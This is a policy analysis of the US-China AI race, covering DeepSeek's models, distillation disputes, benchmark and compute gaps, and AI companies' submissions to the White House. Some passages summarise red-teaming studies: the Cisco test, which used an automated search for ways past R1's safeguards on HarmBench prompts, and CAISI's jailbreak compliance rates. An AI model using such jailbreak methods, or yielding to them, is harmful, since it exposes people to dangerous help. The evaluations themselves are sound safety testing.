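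### Whether race talk could start a race

Critics of the beat-China argument fear that it could be self-fulfilling. If Americans announce that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else, Chinese leaders who might have been content to follow a year or two behind could decide that waiting is too risky and fund a program of their own. Americans would then cite that program as proof that China had been racing all along. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, that the rhetoric of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict.

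Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not see China publicly acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but argue that it may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold. The writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, grants that the United States could easily win if no other country were racing, but asks what it would do after winning.

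There is little direct evidence of this effect. Samm Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it shows how such language could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution.

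Further evidence suggests that China reacts to what the United States does. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, finds that the 2026 plan focuses more on security than the previous one, which officials drafted before the main American chip controls. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of American restrictions and Chinese responses. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But a company cut off from foreign chips will look for alternatives regardless of what American politicians say about AGI. China also launched large state funds for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls or the talk of an AGI race.

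The Chinese record also counts against the strongest form of the prophecy. By March 2026, American executives and officials had talked loudly about an AI race for three years, and a congressional commission had publicly asked for a Manhattan Project. Beijing's visible response on AGI was one clause and some feasibility studies, so talk alone does not seem to have provoked a larger one. An American government program that looked close to success would alarm Beijing far more. The prophecy therefore remains a good reason for caution about the commission's proposal, but it is a weaker objection to a speech or an advertisement.

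### Official talks

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but the talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Transformer had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Bessent had written that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

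A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the first meeting took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that during Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Urgent*, 2026). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

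China could take part in these talks and still be interested in AGI. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while both continued to build them, and the September agreement, as Xinhua reported it, does not limit what anyone may develop. But the talks do weaken the assumption behind Schmidt's objection to the 2023 pause, that China would carry on while America stopped. Beijing has at least agreed to discuss the risks, though nobody has tested whether it would accept a limit that the United States also accepted. The former American officials in Chow's article argue, more practically, that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

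## DeepSeek and the evidence on Chinese capability

In November 2024 the Commission reported that Chinese models were at least a year behind American ones. Five weeks later DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company the commissioners had not discussed, released a model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1. A week later Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and people with opposing views on AI policy were citing R1 as proof that they were right.

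### The models and what they cost

To make R1, DeepSeek took the base version of V3, a large language model, and trained it further on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and did not prescribe the style or length of the reasoning. In an experimental version given only this further training, accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its own model of this kind, in September 2024.

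In DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company compared its model with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | What it covers | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (a rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
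| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek measured R1's scores itself but took o1's from OpenAI's reports, because it found o1 hard to access from mainland China. The scores therefore did not come from tests run under the same conditions. Independent support came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On 24 January R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for the style of the answers. R1 appears to have roughly matched o1 at mathematics and programming contests, but it knew fewer facts. OpenAI had by then shown results from o1's successor, o3, so matching o1 did not quite mean matching the best American work.

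The widely quoted cost of $6 million is for V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek first published a cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, CTV News reported. That covered the extra training on top of V3, so the two runs together cost about $5.9 million at the assumed rent, excluding research.

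DeepSeek did use far less computing time, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that Meta had used 30.84 million chip hours, on better chips, for Llama 3.1 405B, a similar model that performed about the same or worse. That is 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek used.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, that the saving was roughly what should have been expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of the year before, so by his reckoning a cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If the true figure was $30 million, for example, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is no better than the trend. Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic spent,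 and Amodei was assessing a competitor, but he accepted DeepSeek's own figure for V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 was a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips, and it was legal to sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers made up for much of the slower speed by arranging the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The company probably owned many more chips than it used for V3. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. These reportedly included some H100s, which nobody could legally have sold to China. Nvidia, however, said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

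### Three lessons from one model

On 27 January David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 is poor evidence for this claim. While the order was in force, its reporting duties did not stop OpenAI from releasing o1 months before DeepSeek had anything similar. American companies might have been further ahead without the order, but a Chinese model's test scores cannot show that.

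Other commentators concluded that chip controls had failed, since DeepSeek had caught up with o1 despite them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues more carefully that controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models close to the frontier. V3 is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

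Amodei concluded instead that R1 made the export controls even more important. He argued that they were not meant to stop a company getting tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought a country could not smuggle chips on that scale. In his view, both countries would have such AI if China could get the chips by other means, but if it could not, the United States and its allies might take a long-lasting lead. He also thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when the new kind of training was still cheap enough for several companies to do it well. He predicted that this would soon end as costs rose.

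RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports part of this case. Export controls can hold back a whole country's AI industry, which also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, more easily than they can stop a single training run. The controls could therefore have been working when DeepSeek released R1. The difference also makes the argument harder to refute, because supporters can treat almost any single Chinese model as consistent with it. Amodei did make a testable prediction, that the gap in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

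The three readings differ mainly in what they assume would have happened otherwise. Sacks needed to know how fast American companies would have moved without Biden's order, and both sides of the chip dispute needed to know what Chinese companies would have built without the controls. R1 changed the claim about Chinese capability a great deal, but it could not show what would have happened in either case.

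### The distillation dispute

Within ten days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. This can be far cheaper than developing the same capabilities independently. Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had done this. That is hard to reconcile with his view that R1 showed the harm done by American rules, because if R1 was largely a copy, it is weak evidence of how quickly either country could innovate.

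OpenAI did not publish its evidence. DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges some indirect copying, because the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but says the researchers did not add such text on purpose.

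R1's reasoning probably did not depend on copying o1, for two reasons. First, OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could have collected final answers but not the steps that led to them. Second, other laboratories have tried DeepSeek's published recipe, and their attempts suggested that it was good enough without OpenAI's examples, according to Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper. He told Scientific American that he still could not be completely sure about R1. Neither reason rules out copying at other stages of training, and DeepSeek has not released its training data.

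In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China in a memo that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had used IP addresses, payment methods and other records to trace the accounts, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers.

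Anthropic's account is much more detailed than anything OpenAI published in 2025, but only Anthropic and its partners can examine the evidence it describes. It also has little to do with R1. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity, which involved Claude and not o1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total, though a small number can still matter at the last stages of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples at one such stage of R1, so 150,000 would be a little under a fifth of a similar set.

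Anthropic also argued that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on what they had taken from American models, and so did not prove that chip controls were failing. The number of exchanges cannot establish that dependence. Establishing it would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them, which only the Chinese companies could do. A year earlier, Amodei had taken no position on distillation and still thought DeepSeek's results were compatible with effective controls, so his argument for the controls does not depend on the accusation.

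Fortune (2026) questioned where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objects to competitors using it in breach of Anthropic's terms. Whether distillation can continue matters more to the capability claim than whether it is fair. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, they will stay fairly close to American companies while they have access, because each better American model gives them better answers to learn from, but they will lose ground when those companies block them.

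### Measuring the gap between models

Most estimates measure the gap in months, by finding when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. In January 2025 Amodei said V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, according to TIME. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates a lag of three to six months. These estimates are fairly close, but they depend heavily on which tests are used.

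The Trump administration ran its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

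Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's results support the claim that DeepSeek was behind, but "far" is a stretch for a gap of that size. Lutnick's department also had an interest in promoting American products. Some of the most striking results were about security. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That is a good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't measure how far behind Chinese developers are in capability.

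CAISI also found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 at a similar level of performance. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that the newer V4 Pro was cheaper than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The 2026 evaluation also shows how two models can look almost equal or far apart. CAISI ran both V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on these tests:

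| Test | What it covers | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |

The science questions alone would suggest that China had caught up, but PortBench shows a gap of 16 points. One reason for the difference is that both models answer nearly all the science questions correctly, so the test can no longer separate them. Another is that the science questions are public, so a model may have seen them, or very similar ones, in training. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. DeepSeek filters known test questions out of its training data by looking for matching text,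 but it concedes in *DeepSeek-R1* that this cannot catch a paraphrase.

CAISI combined the tests into an overall rating for each model, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 got 999 and V4 Pro got 800, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro's overall rating was level with that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old.

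CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is the better measure of general ability, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included private ones. But the estimate depends on CAISI's choice to give hacking as much weight as mathematics, which makes sense for a government worried about security. A school choosing a mathematics tutor would care about the first row of the table, where the Chinese model is ahead.

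User votes usually make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, uses both votes and tests, which are easy to mix up. Its 2025 edition reported that from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. *US vs China*, a web page that collects such figures, dates the range of 17.5 to 31.6 points to early 2023 and contrasts it with a gap of 2.7 points from the 2026 edition.

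The 2.7 figure, however, comes from the Arena leaderboard, which uses a different scale. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players is meaningful. If the figure is 2.7% of a rating of around 1,500, the American model has a small lead of about 40 points, and users would prefer it roughly 56% of the time. But people mostly vote on everyday questions, which many models answer well, so the votes are weak evidence of how the models compare at hacking or week-long software projects.

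### Chips and computing power

The gap looks much larger in compute. Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their calculations per second. According to *US vs China*, Epoch AI counted about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China in March 2025, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The count covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so it would miss any large cluster its owner did not disclose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

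Counting chips by location understates what Chinese companies can use. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites a *South China Morning Post* report that China would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The commissioners had described this kind of cloud rental in 2024. Such rental complicates Amodei's argument, because a country that cannot import millions of chips may still be able to rent them. However, the provider can cut off access to rented chips, which is harder to do with chips already in China.

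China is furthest behind in making chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye conclude from these figures that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and they expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

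The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei. It calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they used all their advanced capacity for that purpose. But a finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which Epoch AI expects to be Huawei's main constraint until about 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Both forecasts could therefore be right about factories, but the lower one is a better guide to how many chips Huawei can sell.

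H100-equivalents are also an imprecise unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they reflect a chip's peak speed, which leaves out much of what determines useful work. Epoch AI's articles imply that a B300 is worth 2.5 H100s in one case and about 3.5 in another, probably because a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. An error of that size would not change the conclusion when the gap is 25-fold.

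The newest estimate covers a single site, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

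Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed one, and the two countries can't be compared by their largest sites alone. Chinese companies can apparently rent about 12 times Horinger's capacity abroad, and Horinger itself has around 40 times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3.

### Why a huge gap in chips can be a small gap in time

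China's lag of only eight months seems surprisingly short, given that AI Futures Project thinks the United States has about five times as much compute. The group attributes part of this to both countries dividing their chips among many companies. No American developer can use the whole national total for one model.

The speed of progress explains a good deal more. If Amodei is right that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of four each year, and every company also triples its training compute each year, then each company's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a company with a fifth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about eight months. With a fourteenth, the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, it would take a little over a year. The tripling is an invented figure, but any fast rate gives a similar result.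 A lag of eight months is therefore about what one would expect from the chip gap, even if Chinese companies copied nothing.

A lag of eight months can also therefore reflect a very large difference in resources. If progress slowed, the same shortage of chips would put China more months behind, because it would take longer to make up the missing factor of five.

The controls may explain only part of that shortage. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Public reports suggest that these companies also spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, so with the same budgets and no controls, they would still have had about a quarter as much compute. But they might have budgeted more if they could have bought better chips, so the two causes are hard to separate.

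Electricity is the main input on which China leads. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the AI gap with the United States. As TIME observes, chips are the bottleneck for now, so the extra power will matter most if China gets many more chips.

### Adoption, and the position in late 2026

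Chinese developers have done best with open-weight models. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, where it was the most popular model of its kind. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, partly because few people had used them before. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. China leads here partly because American companies keep most of their strongest models closed. The lead still matters to businesses and governments that want to run a capable model on their own machines. Downloads are a poor guide to total use because people reach the leading American models through apps and paid services without downloading them.

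The best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, suggested in late November that the American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine. He reported that the American government and laboratories had moved that month to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together. Nine months is close to CAISI's estimate from May, so the increase may reflect a different way of measuring more than a real change.

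### How the earlier capability claims have fared

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang claimed, without citing a source, that Chinese models were no longer more than a year behind. Most estimates have supported that claim for almost two years. Toner, Xiao and Ding's description of the gap as "years, not months" has not held up, but later figures confirm what they wrote about Chinese developers' dependence on foreign chips.

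The commissioners' estimates of the gap in models came from the first half of 2024 and already overstated it when the commissioners published them. Their estimate that China was about five years behind in making the most advanced chips looks much more accurate, since Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind. Chris Lehane's estimate of six months to three years was right, but this is unremarkable because the range includes almost every serious estimate.

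Amodei's forecasts had mixed results. He expected the gap in compute to grow greatly. In January 2025 he guessed that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies, and by November 2026 the largest American site had about 14 times the capacity of one of China's largest. These figures compare different things, but they show fairly clearly that the gap grew. He also expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly, but it did not. He had estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind American models. Sixteen months after R1's release, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, so the American lead in models had hardly changed.

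Anthropic attributes this to distillation, but rented chips and good engineering could also explain it, and the published evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the restrictions of November 2026 cut off Chinese developers' access to American models and rented chips, and their lag then grows well beyond nine months during 2027, both Anthropic's explanation and the case for the controls will look stronger.

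## March 2025: what AI developers told the White House

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Three days later he signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan, and on 6 February the government asked the public what should be in it. AI developers therefore wrote their answers while policymakers in Washington were still alarmed about R1.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) invited comments on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone could send up to 15 pages by 15 March, on about 20 suggested topics or any other aspect of AI policy. Respondents had to let the government reuse their words without attribution, so their wording could end up in the AI Action Plan.

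In the notice, officials asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and stated as fact that Biden's executive order had hampered innovation. They did not name China, but Axios (2025) reported that the administration had made clear that beating China was a major priority, so companies knew what their readers cared about. One of those readers, Michael Kratsios, ran the science office and was a former managing director of Scale AI, according to Transformer.

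The government received 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and irrelevant ones, according to the NITRD page that hosts them. Just Security reviewed a selection from companies, trade groups and think tanks, and found that concern about China's progress "permeates nearly every submission". This fairly describes the organisations that lobby in Washington, but it is weak evidence about the other ten thousand or so responses.

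### OpenAI's requests

Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's submission, which uses all 15 pages. It names China or its ruling party more than 30 times. The requests fall into five groups, and he attached a claim about China to each:

| Request | Claim about China | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary federal partnership that shields companies from state laws on frontier models | China gains from state laws because they are easier to enforce against American companies | Inference, plus a count of 781 state bills |
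| Fair use for training data | Chinese developers will have "unfettered access" to copyrighted work, and without the same access America loses | Inference from China's support for key industries |
| Easier chip exports to more countries, with strict limits on China | China will coerce countries that need AI and infrastructure money into using its systems | Comparison with Huawei |
| Faster permits, new power lines, tax credits and loans | Money waiting for AI projects will go to ones backed by the Party | Assertion |
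| Faster government purchasing and security clearances | China is moving towards ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military | Assertion |

In footnotes, Lehane cited surveys of what American parents think about their children's prospects and AI skills. He linked to only one outside source for his claims about China, a test of R1 by the networking company Cisco.

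Some of the unsourced claims are sound. Lehane described a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" without a citation. He could have cited the State Council's 2017 plan, which set that date for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation. But he made the claim in a sentence about America approaching AGI, so a reader could easily conclude that 2030 was Beijing's deadline for AGI, although the plan sets no such deadline.

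He was more careful about R1. He called its reasoning "at best on par with several US models", which is close to what the tests showed, and said R1 mattered mainly as a gauge of the competition. He thought the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence in March 2025. A company that wanted only to frighten its readers would have left out the concession about R1's reasoning. But OpenAI also had customers, and would not have wanted to tell them that a free Chinese model was better than its own.

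Lehane then listed four strategic advantages that China had. As an authoritarian state, it could quickly gather data, energy, talent and money, and it could spread its AI through Belt and Road, its program of foreign infrastructure projects. The other two were American state laws and uncertainty over American and European copyright, which OpenAI wanted to change anyway. He listed no Chinese weaknesses, though Chinese companies had far fewer advanced chips and had to pass government tests before releasing a chatbot to the public.

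His point about state laws has some merit. California would find it much harder to sue a company in Hangzhou than one in San Francisco, especially over a model that people have already downloaded. But 781 is the number of AI bills that state legislators had proposed, and many bills never become law. The figure doesn't show how much the laws would cost OpenAI, or whether that cost would be large enough to matter in competition with China. The only example he named was SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

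The claim about investment is weaker. Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI infrastructure, and that if America did not move fast the money would flow to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". Some investors in the Gulf or Asia might well have put money into either country. American investors had much less choice, because Treasury rules had barred them from many investments in advanced Chinese AI since January 2025. Lehane gave no example of an investor choosing between the two countries.

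In an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he made a better case, saying that the United States was ahead on talent and chips but that China was moving fast on energy. This fits the later evidence and is a specific reason to care about power lines. In the submission he asked for a National Transmission Highway Act, modelled on the 1956 law that paid for the interstate highways, and for priority ratings on turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centres. The request for priority ratings resembles the Commission's DX rating and has the same limits.

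Lehane's detailed case for government purchasing does not mention China. He wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and that there was no clear evidence the longer process protected government data better. If he was right, the government should fix the process regardless of competition with China.

### The Cisco test

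Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and warned that its users gave up their privacy and security. The link to Cisco is on the words "privacy and security".

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 testing how easily someone could get harmful answers out of R1. They drew 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 kinds of harmful request in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each prompt, they ran a program that searched for a way past the model's safeguards, and they counted the share of prompts for which it succeeded. They set each model to its least random mode so that others could reproduce the results, and people checked whether the software had identified refusals correctly.

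R1 failed to block any of the 50 prompts. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's o1 failed to block 26%, and the other models failed to block between 36% and 96%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports that the 96% belonged to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The best-known American open-weight model therefore blocked two prompts. CX Today noted that R1 did not do considerably worse than Llama or OpenAI's GPT-4o.

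The test does support Lehane's claim that DeepSeek's models are more likely than others to help with illegal activities. The American government's tests that September found an even larger difference between DeepSeek's models and the leading American ones. But Lehane attributed the difference to the Party's view of violations of American intellectual property, and the Cisco results count against that explanation. American models' scores ranged from 26% to 96%, so a developer's priorities seem to matter much more than its nationality.

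Cisco also did not test privacy. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it, but a company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. Someone could still have tampered with the model before release, a concern that Lehane also raised and that the researchers did not examine.

The Cisco post also contains nothing about who controls DeepSeek. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Lehane offered no evidence that the state subsidizes or controls it. His claim that the Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models was better supported, because Chinese law gives the authorities wide powers over companies. This is a weaker claim than saying that the state already runs DeepSeek, and it is true of every other company in China, but it is a good reason to keep the models out of power stations.

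### Would losing fair use end the race?

Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, such as making something new that does not replace the original in the market. AI companies rely on it when they train models on books, articles and websites. In March 2025 *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and no appeals court had decided whether fair use covered training a chatbot.

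Lehane argued that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". His argument has three premises:

1. Chinese developers can train on any copyrighted work they like.
2. American developers could not do so without fair use.
3. The difference in data would be large enough to decide the race.

Lehane said there was "little doubt" about the first premise. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property, but he was probably right about what happens in practice. Chinese officials who want their companies to catch up have little reason to enforce American copyrights strictly.

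The second premise leaves out licences. A company that loses fair use can still pay for the data, and more than 400 people in Hollywood, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies should do just that. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, which quotes their letter, calls it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if it had to license data. (The columnist discloses that he co-hosts a podcast for *The New York Times*, and that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

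The cost of licences would depend on what the courts required. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement covered past copying and did not set a market price, but it gives some idea of the scale. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than 50 times as much. Books are relatively easy to license because they have publishers, but nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, many of whom are impossible to trace. A court order to stop using a finished model would also harm a developer far more than a bill would. Lehane could have made a decent argument from these problems, but he did not discuss licences.

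The third premise is hard to reconcile with Lehane's claim, elsewhere in his submission, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so halving resources reduces intelligence by about 30% of that amount. That would be a serious setback, but companies were then adding computing power quickly enough to make up for it. Data may be harder to replace than chips, and the formula is only a rough rule. Even so, American clusters had several times the computing power of Chinese ones in Epoch AI's count for that month, and it is not obvious why data alone would outweigh that advantage.

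Lehane's requests on copyright were modest. He asked the government to take part in lawsuits and international discussions, track how much data American companies could use, and release more government data. None of these steps would have established that training is fair use if the courts had ruled otherwise. Platformer reports that Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training is fair use. However, judges decide what fair use covers, and they do not have to follow an executive order.

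Events since then have not tested the claim, because American companies kept most of the access that Lehane feared losing. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on the training itself, though one held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books, and the other thought that authors with better evidence would often win. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August 2026, writing that American developers were at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals in training data, among other things, and that policy should reduce such barriers, according to Fortune (2026).

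OpenAI was also in an awkward position because, six weeks before it asked for the freedom to train on other people's work, it had complained that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. The two cases differ legally, since OpenAI's customers agree to terms that forbid this use of its outputs and most authors have no such agreement with OpenAI, but authors might not find that distinction very convincing.

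### What the other developers said about China

Anthropic (2025) used the words "China" and "Chinese" six times in ten pages, mostly to argue for tighter limits on chips and for government testing of powerful models. It reported that in its own early evaluations, DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. It published no data from these tests with the submission. It also conceded that DeepSeek had no capabilities that directly mattered for national security, so R1 would answer dangerous questions, but its answers were not yet much use. Anthropic argued that a later model might answer such questions usefully, and that the government should be able to find out quickly. This inference is sensible and, as Anthropic said, applies equally to American models.

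Anthropic's case for chip limits was less well supported. Less than two months after R1's release, it wrote that existing restrictions had "effectively constrained" America's rivals from making significant advances in AI, but it cited no evidence. Amodei had argued in January that R1 was compatible with effective controls. He may have been right, but that would not show that the controls were effective. Anthropic also wanted the government to ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to reduce the number of chips that buyers in many other countries could order without a review.

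On energy, Anthropic warned about rivals other than China. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and argued that otherwise American developers might move abroad, where authoritarian governments were offering them cheap energy. It cited two articles about data centres in the Middle East.

Google asked for many of the same things as OpenAI. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for a federal override of state laws on frontier models, freedom to train on public copyrighted material, looser export rules, more electricity and faster government purchasing. The 12-page submission named China twice, both times in a passage about patents, and never mentioned DeepSeek.

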